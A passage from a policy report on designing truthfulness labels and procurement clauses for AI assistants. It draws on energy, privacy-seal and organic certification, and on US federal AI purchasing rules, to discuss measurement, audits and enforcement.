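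Virginia chose to study the question first. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) told the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for verification organisations would be feasible. The act passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), and the governor signed it in April. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards, other states' approaches and the cost of a scheme. If it favoured a framework, it also had to consider licensing the verifiers. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The act's list of topics does not include what developers would gain by taking part.

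## Designing a voluntary label that stays honest

The long records of energy, organic and web-privacy labels suggest how to design a truthfulness label. The label should show a measured rate as well as any grade, because manufacturers tend to stop improving once they reach a pass mark. An outside body should run the test, and its income should not depend on whether applicants pass. Somebody also has to punish false claims by companies that never joined the scheme. Measurement is the hardest part to copy, because a refrigerator uses about the same electricity every day, while an assistant's falsehood rate depends on what people ask and can change with the next update.

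### A pass mark or a graded scale

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started ENERGY STAR in 1992 as a voluntary label with a single pass level. A manufacturer may put the blue logo on a refrigerator that uses sufficiently less electricity than the federal limit. The European Union's compulsory energy label grades every refrigerator on sale there from A to G, so a wasteful model has to display a bad grade. US federal law also requires a yellow EnergyGuide label with each model's estimated energy use and running cost.

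Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used this overlap to work out which label buyers rely on. The study covers about 137,000 refrigerator purchases at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. Some models lost the logo in that period, mostly because EPA had raised the pass level, so Houde could compare sales of the same refrigerator with and without the logo. The estimates below come from these purchases rather than from a survey.

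| Household income | Weighed local electricity costs | Relied on the logo | Ignored energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% |

Buyers who relied on the logo would pay $163 to $430 for it, depending on income, on top of the value of the electricity they expected to save. Houde suggests that they may have enjoyed helping the environment, or assumed that a certified refrigerator was better in other ways. The logo also seems to have drawn some people away from the more accurate yellow label. In a simulation without the logo, buyers were about $5 to $12 better off on average. The effect is small, and the simulation holds products and prices fixed, so it leaves out any improvements manufacturers made to refrigerators because of the logo.

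The ENERGY STAR logo did have some effect on what manufacturers built. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that American refrigerators from 2003 to 2010 fell into two clusters, models that just met the federal limit on energy use and models that just met the ENERGY STAR level. EPA tightened that level from 10% below the federal limit to 15% below in 2004 and 20% below in 2008, and manufacturers quickly adjusted their certified models to meet it. Few went further unless EPA had announced a new level. Certified models cost 1% to 6% more than similar ones without the logo.

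I expect a pass mark for AI assistants to work in much the same way. If the mark is a falsehood rate of 5%, the developer of an assistant at 7% has good reason to reach 5% but little reason to aim for 3%. Some users would also read too much into the logo. A tenant might take it to mean that Tally keeps personal data safe, which the certifier never examined.

A graded scale rewards improvement at more points, but it requires precise measurement. Suppose Tally's true falsehood rate is 5% and the certifier asks 1,000 questions. The margin of error is about

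1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

A truthfulness label should have only a few wide classes. If each class were one point wide, Tally would often be put in the wrong one. Using more questions reduces the margin of error, to 0.8 points with 3,000 and 0.4 with 10,000, but someone has to mark every answer. Singapore's cybersecurity label for connected devices has only four levels.

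Even a perfectly measured grade would apply only to the questions used in the test. Tally could deserve an A for tenancy rules and a D for medicines, and an average of the two would mislead anyone who asks mainly about medicines. Separate grades by subject would help, but developers would advertise their best one.

A truthfulness label shouldn't copy ENERGY STAR's practice of setting different limits for different kinds of refrigerator. The federal limit on electricity use varies with a refrigerator's size and design, and ENERGY STAR sets its own limit a certain percentage lower, so a large certified model can use more electricity than a small uncertified one. The equivalent for AI would be to allow small, cheap models a higher falsehood rate. That might be fair to their developers, but a user would reasonably assume that a certified assistant makes fewer false statements than an uncertified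 one.

### Self-declaration or an outside test

For its first 18 years, ENERGY STAR relied mostly on companies to declare that their own products qualified. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for certification of 20 products that didn't exist. ENERGY STAR approved 15, rejected two and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

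ENERGY STAR approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It also approved an air cleaner that the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached, and it approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. Two of the fake companies then received enquiries from real businesses that had found them on the ENERGY STAR website and wanted to buy their products.

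The programme required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. It rejected a light bulb for lack of certification by a designated laboratory, and a fan after officials checked with the trade association that was supposed to have tested it. But for the air cleaner, which also needed outside verification, officials accepted an email from the fake company saying that the product met the standard. Requiring an outside test doesn't help much unless officials confirm the result with the tester.

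The investigation showed that cheating was easy, but it didn't measure how many real manufacturers cheated. GAO also didn't test the post-certification checks that officials cited in their defence. Those checks covered few models, though. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that EPA tested 244 models between 2002 and 2009, in a programme that by then covered more than 40,000.

Since January 2011, a recognised certification body has had to approve each new ENERGY STAR product using results from a recognised laboratory. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might take part less because of the cost. The programme has continued, and EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* now reports more than 20 certification bodies and 500 laboratories.

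A truthfulness label would start from a worse position than the appliance label did. Appliance makers already had to measure every model for the yellow label and the federal limit, so Houde describes the original self-declaration as essentially costless for them. AI developers have no compulsory truthfulness test whose results they could reuse, so the first label would have to cover the whole cost of testing.

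Self-declared falsehood rates would also be difficult to screen. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the alarm clock's description, because its energy figure had passed an automated plausibility check. A declared falsehood rate of 4% would look plausible too, and the form might contain nothing as odd as a petrol engine to alert a human reader.

An outside test can still fail to measure what customers experience. GAO's 2010 report cites findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. An AI developer has more opportunity to do this because it could give the certifier's account a slower, more careful setting than customers get. ENERGY STAR's certifiers retest products taken from shops or warehouses when possible, and they are not allowed to let the manufacturer choose the sample. A truthfulness certifier could similarly ask its questions through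 ordinary paid accounts.

Repeated attempts are another way to beat an honest test. GAO's fake furnace won approval after five submissions. Suppose a certifier passes any assistant that gets at most 50 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and Tally's true rate is 5.5%. Tally should fail, but it has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can try four times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass is about

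1 − 0.73⁴ ≈ 72%.

The label should count every attempt at certification, including attempts with rival certifiers. Otherwise a developer could keep paying certifiers until one passed its system.

### Retesting and raising the standard

ENERGY STAR's certifiers retest some products every year. In many categories they must retest at least 10% of models, according to EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023). EPA may nominate up to half of the models to be retested, and the certifiers pick the rest at random.

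EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023 and that 94% complied. The compliance rate for all labelled products could be higher, because past failures and complaints can influence which models EPA nominates for retesting. EPA disqualified 74 models that year, including some that had failed in earlier years. Of the 74, 45 were lighting products, and the agency now supervises bulb makers with high failure rates more closely.

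A retest of a refrigerator mainly checks whether the factory still makes the product it submitted for testing. An AI developer can replace the model behind Tally overnight, and checking a tenth of certified assistants each year would miss most of these changes. A certificate could name an exact version and lapse when the developer replaces it. But with new models every few weeks, Tally would spend much of the year without a label.

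A short automatic test at every update would be more practical, with a full test at longer intervals. The short test can catch a serious decline even if it is much too small for grading. Suppose Tally's certified falsehood rate is 5% and the certifier asks 400 questions after each update. The certifier would expect about 20 wrong answers and could treat 29 or more as an alarm. If the update had doubled the rate to 10%, the alarm would sound about 98% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would still sound about 3% of the time, so the certifier could run a longer test before taking the label away.

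ENERGY STAR has used a two-stage rule of this kind. In 2011, GAO described how it worked for products that had qualified on several samples. If a single unit missed the standard by less than 5%, the product needed no further testing. After a larger miss, the certifier tested three more units and analyzed all the results statistically.

A label can also lose its value without any cheating, because products improve. Around two-thirds of refrigerators and washing machines sold in the EU in 2006 were in class A, according to the European Commission's *European energy labels* (2021). The EU responded by adding A+, A++ and A+++, and by 2017 more than 90% of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were above A. A shopper could easily have mistaken an A for a top grade when it was close to the worst on sale.

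The extra grades seem to have weakened the label. In *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (2012), Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen had people in Germany choose between imaginary televisions. Those who saw the scale with plus signs gave less weight to energy efficiency and more to price than those who saw the A to G scale.

In 2021 the EU returned energy labels for the first groups of products to an A to G scale, initially leaving class A empty. The European Commission explained to consumers that an A+++ refrigerator could become a C while using as much electricity as before. The European consumer organisation BEUC's factsheet *The New Energy Label Back to the A-G Scale!* (2017) gives the trigger for the next rescaling as 30% of products in class A, or 50% in A and B together. A fixed trigger is useful because manufacturers with good grades will always prefer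 to wait. Even so, the European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020) found that significant delays in regulation had reduced the policy's effect.

ENERGY STAR has its own triggers for revising its specifications. A 2009 agreement called for updates about every two years for fast-changing products such as office equipment, and for a review of appliance specifications at least every three years or when about 35% of shipments qualified. The aim was for roughly the best quarter of models to qualify. In one review, EPA estimated that 87% of standard dishwashers would meet the existing specification, so it wrote a new one that it expected 21% to meet.

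Copying these rules would create a problem for truthfulness. If Tally gives tenants a wrong answer 5% of the time, it is equally dangerous to them whether its rivals' error rate is 10% or 1%. A buyer can use a grade relative to the market to find the best assistant, but a housing office also needs to know whether the best one is good enough. The label should therefore print the falsehood rate and the test date, which stay the same even if a relative grade changes.

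The rate can also change when certifiers replace worn-out questions, as they have to and as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026. A certifier could run the old and new questions on the same group of assistants during the changeover and publish both sets of results. Buyers would then have some idea of how much of a change came from the questions.

A label for software can be updated more easily than a printed one. A label on Tally's website could load the latest result for whatever version is running, and disappear if that version has no result. New EU energy labels carry a QR code that leads to the product's entry in a public database (European Commission, 2026), but the printed grade on a refrigerator in a shop can't change until somebody replaces the sticker.

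This maintenance needs a stable owner. The Trump administration tried to end ENERGY STAR's funding in 2025, before Congress set aside at least $33 million for fiscal 2026, according to Facilities Dive. ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* reports that the Department of Energy took over from EPA as the lead agency in March 2026. The two agencies had finalised a transition plan by September. An appliance standard can still work fairly well after a year without updates, but a set of truthfulness questions might be nearly useless by then.

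### When certifiers earn nothing by refusing

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that many of the web's best-known companies displayed in the 2000s. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He took roughly half a million of the most popular websites from an internet provider's records and matched them with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine.

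To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. The systems entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
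| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites (874 out of 516,183) and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 out of 13,198). Visitors should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, even though nearly 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy.

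Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test and might be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and separately adjusted for popularity and type of site. The association between TRUSTe's seal and failing the test was weaker among the complicated sites but still statistically significant.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe had a financial reason to approve sites, since it collected up to $7,999 a year from a certified site and no such fee from one it turned away. It also relied heavily on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. The problem seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Worse sites could profit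 from the reputation early members had built. This trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it assumes that sites behaved in the 1990s as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad sites. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, that a database error had put a third on its list, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

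Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certificate for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that both had engaged in bad practices throughout. Edelman also disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's objection to the measurement had some merit. Its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. But the seal could still mislead ordinary visitors, who probably didn't know what the rules left out. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

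BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and Edelman presents it as a better model. The evidence for that is thin, since it depends on three bad sites out of 287 and none of the estimates for BBBOnLine is statistically significant. The detailed reviews also led to a backlog of applications and few members, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

A truthfulness certifier that charges developers would face the same temptation, and California's new rule on verifiers' fees deals with only part of it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a more thorough remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and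 researchers rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, it is hard to say which mattered most, but a label scheme could adopt all of them.

Bad truthfulness certificates should at least be easier to expose than bad privacy seals. Someone who gave an email address to a certified site couldn't see who sold it, but anyone can ask Tally a few hundred questions and check the answers. A rival developer would have a good reason to do so.

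### Reserving a word by law

The arrangement for organic food is stronger because the law restricts who can make the claim. American farmers don't have to use the word "organic", but under the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 and the rules that took effect in 2002, those who do generally need a certificate from a body accredited by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Knowingly misusing the word can lead to a civil fine for each violation, which the original act set at up to $10,000.

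Farms with no more than $5,000 a year in organic sales don't need a certificate, but they must still follow the growing rules and can't display the USDA seal. A truthfulness scheme would probably benefit from a similar exemption, so that students don't have to pay for a full test of their projects. The number of users would be a better measure of size than sales, because a free assistant can have millions of users and almost no revenue.

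Organic farmers choose and pay their certifiers, much as websites chose and paid TRUSTe. The difference is that organic certifiers must inspect every farm each year, and USDA can suspend them. These controls haven't prevented large frauds. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, most of it falsely labelled as organic. A federal court sentenced him to just over ten years in prison in 2019. James Wolf, a Minnesota farmer, later pleaded guilty to a similar scheme that brought in about $46 million.

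Constant had real certified fields, but he sold far more organic grain than they could have produced. An inspector who looked only at the fields might have found nothing wrong. Imports had a similar weakness. In 2017 the Washington Post traced a shipment of 36 million pounds of ordinary soybeans from Ukraine through Turkey to California. The beans were labeled organic along the way, which raised their value by about $4 million.

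USDA's *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* rule, which businesses have had to follow since March 2024, targets these gaps. Many brokers and traders who were previously exempt must now be certified, and each import needs an electronic certificate. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year and check whether the quantities bought, grown and sold add up. It's too early to say how much fraud the rule has stopped.

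AI has a close equivalent of the uncertified grain trader. Suppose a developer's model earns a certificate, and another company builds Tally on it, adding its own instructions and an out-of-date database of benefit rules. Tally may then make many false statements the original model wouldn't. If the law let the company advertise Tally with the model's certificate, the label would be accurate only about the original model, which Tally's users never see. The certificate should cover the finished product, or at least state plainly that it doesn't.

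Organic food also shows that a protected claim can earn money. The USDA study *Changes in Retail Organic Price Premiums from 2004 to 2010* (2016), by Andrea Carlson and Edward Jaenicke, found that the organic versions of all 17 products it compared cost more in 2010, from 7% more for spinach to 82% more for eggs. Part of this premium pays for more expensive farming, so not all of it is a reward for certification. A high premium also makes fraud more profitable.

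Organic products brought in $71.6 billion in 2024, according to the Organic Trade Association, but organic food was still only about 6% of American food sales after more than two decades of federal rules. A protected truthfulness claim might likewise serve a minority of careful buyers well while most people kept using uncertified assistants.

A truthfulness label would be easier to police than an organic one in one way, because a certifier can test an assistant's answers directly. Organic rules concern how farmers grow food, and a buyer usually can't tell a conventional soybean from an organic one, so enforcement depends on paperwork. Choosing the protected word would be harder. Food companies that don't qualify as organic can often say "natural", and an AI developer that couldn't say "truthful" would say "reliable" or "grounded in facts". A narrow phrase such as "certified falsehood rate"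 would be easier to define and would leave everyday words unrestricted.

### Who punishes false accuracy claims

A label's owner can punish members through trademark law and contracts. EPA does this for ENERGY STAR because it has no special enforcement powers for the program. Under the 2011 procedure, a certifier had two days to report a failed test and the manufacturer had 20 days to respond before EPA decided. Manufacturers complained to GAO that they couldn't sell in many markets without the label, yet had no independent body to hear an appeal. GAO recommended that EPA consider creating one. A truthfulness label should have an appeals process from the start, because developers will dispute judgments about their systems' answers more often than appliance makers dispute electricity readings.

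These powers don't cover a developer that never joins and publishes its own figure, but ordinary consumer protection law does. In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, said the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

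A rate that low requires an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, *n* must satisfy

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* ≈ 300,000. The reviewers would also have to catch every severe error and agree on what "severe" means. This doesn't establish that the figure was false, but few companies could support such a claim from a normal testing programme.

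Pieces denied breaking the law and said that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the question, and Pieces paid no fine. The settlement lets the company keep advertising accuracy figures if it explains what each figure means and how it was calculated, or if it hires an independent auditor and keeps its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. These terms are a sensible minimum for any self-declared falsehood rate, and Texas obtained them without a law about AI truthfulness.

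In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent tests, which is hardly better than a coin toss if half the samples are by people. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for a much wider range of text. Under the order, finalised in August 2025, the company must have and keep reliable evidence for its accuracy claims, notify customers about the order and report to the FTC. Workado paid no fine, though breaking the order could be expensive.

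A truthfulness label could fail in the same way, even though Workado's product judged text and didn't answer questions. A developer could test Tally on tax questions and advertise the result without mentioning tax. The label would then be misleading even though the number was correct, so the phrase "on these questions" has to appear as prominently as the figure.

A label would have to fill a gap in consumer protection law. Regulators usually enforce that law after customers have relied on a claim, and the FTC's approach may change, since it proposed a statement on AI accuracy in 2026. The law also does little about developers that publish no figures. If regulators pursue every doubtful figure but developers face no penalty for publishing none, cautious developers may stop publishing them.

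## Making truthfulness a condition of purchase

A large buyer can refuse to buy from developers that publish no falsehood rate. Since December 2025, the US government has made truthfulness a condition of its new contracts for language models. So far it relies mainly on documents from vendors and has set no maximum falsehood rate. A study of green-building rules in California suggests that government purchasing can spread a certificate to private customers, but the cities in that study asked for a specific certificate.

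### What a buyer can demand

A purchasing condition works if the contract is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying. Suppose Tally's falsehood rate is 10%, and getting it down to 5% would cost the developer $600,000 a year. A national housing agency whose contract brings in $1 million of profit can insist on 5%. A city housing office whose contract brings in $50,000 can't do so alone, but 20 such offices could if they all used the same clause.

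Unlike an ordinary user, a government or a big company can also test Tally before signing a contract, ask for records of complaints and hold back payment.

Other customers won't necessarily get the improved Tally. If the more truthful version costs more to run or declines more questions, the developer may offer it only to the agency.

### The federal truth-seeking rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideology.

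The order requires agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", says models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle is ideological neutrality. Critics consider both principles political.

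Taken literally, the first principle would rule out every language model on the market, since all of them state some falsehoods, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, and told it to allow for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and give vendors latitude. It also said that no outside party could enforce the order in court, so a citizen misled by a federal chatbot can't sue under it.

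OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. It exempts national security systems and models under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still look into the open-source models before using them. Agencies had to include the principles in new solicitations immediately. They should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. They also had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

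The memo sets out two levels of documentation. Agencies must request the first from every vendor and can ask for the second if they want more assurance.

| Level | What the agency requests | What it might reveal about Tally's truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | Uses that the developer forbids, such as medical advice |
| Minimum | Model, system or data cards (summaries of how the developer built and tested the product) | Known risks, and often some benchmark scores |
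| Minimum | Guides for users | Advice on when to check an answer |
| Minimum | A way for users to send feedback | Individual false answers, once people are using it |
| Enhanced | Training steps and system prompts that affect factual accuracy | What the developer did to reduce falsehoods |
| Enhanced | Results of the vendor's own evaluations | Scores for accuracy or honesty |
| Enhanced | Features such as source citations and tools for comparing models | How easily staff can check answers |
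| Enhanced | Changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Whether the finished product differs from the original model |

The enhanced level also covers content filters, attempts to provoke biased outputs, training that took place abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators.

An agency could get something close to a falsehood rate from the vendor's evaluations, but it would have to ask for them, and the vendor would normally have chosen the test questions. OMB does not require a particular test, a maximum falsehood rate or a certificate from an outside body. The vendor's self-declaration is stronger than a claim on a website because it is part of a contract and the vendor can lose money over it. But a vendor can meet the documentation requirement even if it accurately reports that 30% of its system's answers are wrong.

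OMB says agencies should state that the relevant documentation requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract for default. An agency can do so when the vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified, but not over a false answer alone. Under the executive order, a vendor whose contract ends this way after a reasonable period to fix the problem must pay the costs of decommissioning its model.

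Materiality could also matter if a vendor lies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's losses if the falsehood was material. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a term a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but doesn't settle it. If agencies keep paying vendors whose documents they know to be deficient, a court may conclude that the deficiencies weren't material.

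The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, and terms in signed contracts remain in force after the memo expires. Still, a company considering a truthfulness test for federal vendors can count on only about one more year of the policy supporting it.

### From memo to contract

The Department of Energy turned the memo into contract language in May 2026. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), goes further than OMB by telling them to include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations and by requiring accuracy testing before anyone relies on a system. The letter gives no numbers, so each contracting officer has to choose the thresholds.

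The standard clause attached to the letter is more cautious. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, including suitable benchmarks and safeguards against made-up content. It must document the subjects on which the system is less reliable. If the department reports repeated or systematic errors, the contractor must make reasonable corrections at no extra cost, on an agreed timetable. The contractor must also confirm every year that the system still complies. The letter mentions independent testing, but the clause lets the contractor do this yearly check itself.

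The department's penalties are better graded than OMB's. A contractor that materially breaks the clause first gets written notice and time to fix the breach. After that, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions or record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which other agencies consult. It can also end the contract. An agency that depends on an assistant may be reluctant to cancel the contract, so a threat to withhold one payment is probably more believable.

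The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, took longer and changed its mind twice. The table combines two law firms' accounts of the drafts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), with a report on the final text, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

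| Version | The vendor's duty | What the vendor pays for decommissioning if GSA ends the contract for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the model follows both principles | Reasonable costs, with no cap |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that the model follows both principles | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer |
| Final clause, in force since 19 October 2026 | Make reasonable efforts to have the model answer accurately and admit uncertainty | At most 25% of the affected order |

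Neither wording works well for truthfulness. A vendor that promised in June to "ensure" truthful answers would have broken its promise with the first false one, while a vendor that now promises "reasonable efforts" can keep its promise even if its assistant gets one answer in six wrong. A numerical limit, such as "no more than 5% false on these questions", avoids both problems because a vendor can meet it and a buyer can check it.

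The final clause does let the government produce such a number. Will quotes a passage that reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors. The government can also suspend a model at any time. The June draft let it keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against the vendor. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a vendor needs to see the disputed answers to challenge them.

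Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that degrades the truthfulness of outputs. This will be hard to apply without an agreed measurement. Suppose an update raises Tally's falsehood rate from 5% to 7%. If the developer asks 1,000 questions before the update and 1,000 after it, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

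The two-point rise is slightly less than twice that, so the developer could reasonably argue that it was due to chance. A developer that never ran the test would have nothing to report.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, and it overrides conflicting terms of service.

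### A clause with a falsehood rate

A housing agency that wanted more than documents could write something like this into its contract for Tally. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Test.** A tester chosen by the agency puts questions to Tally through an ordinary user account until it has 2,000 factual answers. The questions come from real tenants' enquiries, and the developer doesn't see them beforehand.
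2. **Pass mark.** At most 80 of the 2,000 answers are false, and Tally answers at least 85% of the questions it receives.
3. **Payment for the test.** The agency pays the tester a fixed fee, whatever the result.
4. **Updates.** The developer announces each change of model or instructions, and the tester runs a shorter check before tenants get the new version.
5. **Disputes.** The developer sees every answer marked false and can appeal to a housing lawyer whom both sides accept.
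6. **Remedies.** After a failed test, the developer has 30 days to fix the problem. The agency then withholds 10% of each payment until Tally passes, and may end the contract after 90 days.

A limit of 80 wrong answers, or 4% of the total, suits an agency that wants an actual falsehood rate below 5%. An assistant with an actual rate of 5% would pass only about 2% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would pass more than 99% of the time. An assistant at exactly 4% would pass about half the time, so a sensible developer would aim for a lower rate.

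The 85% rule stops Tally from passing by declining every difficult question. The agency would also want to count dangerous errors separately, because a wrong deadline for an eviction appeal does far more harm than a wrong opening time. A limit of, say, two dangerous errors in 2,000 might matter more than the overall rate.

I think the fourth term would cause the most trouble. A developer whose model is shared by thousands of customers won't want to delay an update for one housing agency. The agency could instead ask to stay on the old version until the check is finished, which is a common arrangement for business software and less of a burden on the developer.

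### Have the rules changed what vendors do?

It is unclear whether any agency has withheld payment or ended a contract because a model gave false answers. Agencies had until March to update their policies, the Department of Energy's clause came out in May, and GSA's took effect in October, so there has been little time for a dispute to reach that point. Disputes may also never become public if the vendor fixes the problem after a private notice.

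The most visible influence ran in the other direction, from sellers to the buyer. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of GSA's June draft, including the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA received more than 75 comments that summer. It then mostly removed the phrase from the clause and changed "ensure" to "reasonable efforts". Even a buyer with market power needs suppliers, so sellers have some market power too when most of the leading ones dislike the same term.

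The truth-seeking duty includes admitting uncertainty, which Artificial Analysis's guessing rate partly measures. In autumn 2026 that rate still ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models, so the federal duty hasn't brought developers to a common level. But we can't tell from these figures how each developer would have behaved without it. A better test would compare changes in falsehood rates between developers that depend on federal contracts and those that don't.

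### Green buildings and the spread of a certificate

Better evidence on purchasing conditions comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied LEED, a private certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. Its grades depend on points earned for features such as efficient water use. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, nearly always LEED. The rules in the study did not apply to private developers, so any rise in private LEED projects would be a side effect.

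The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with a green rule were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, their measure of green tastes. The two matched groups were also similar in income, education and several other measures. The researchers then compared 80 cities that had no rule themselves but bordered a city with one against 291 matched cities.

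| Cities | Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year of the rule | Extra building professionals who passed the LEED exam, per year |
|---|---|---|
| With a rule for public buildings | 2.1 (about 30%) | 9.2 (22%) |
| Next to a city with a rule | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |

The 30% is relative to an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the whole period, so it isn't an annual growth rate.

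The neighbouring cities are important because they hadn't chosen a rule themselves. If private LEED building had risen only in cities with a rule, existing enthusiasm among voters and officials might have explained both the rule and the rise. In a stricter analysis, which followed the same cities before and after a rule, the growth in private registrations was statistically significant for the neighbours. Registrations also grew in the cities with rules, but that growth could have been chance.

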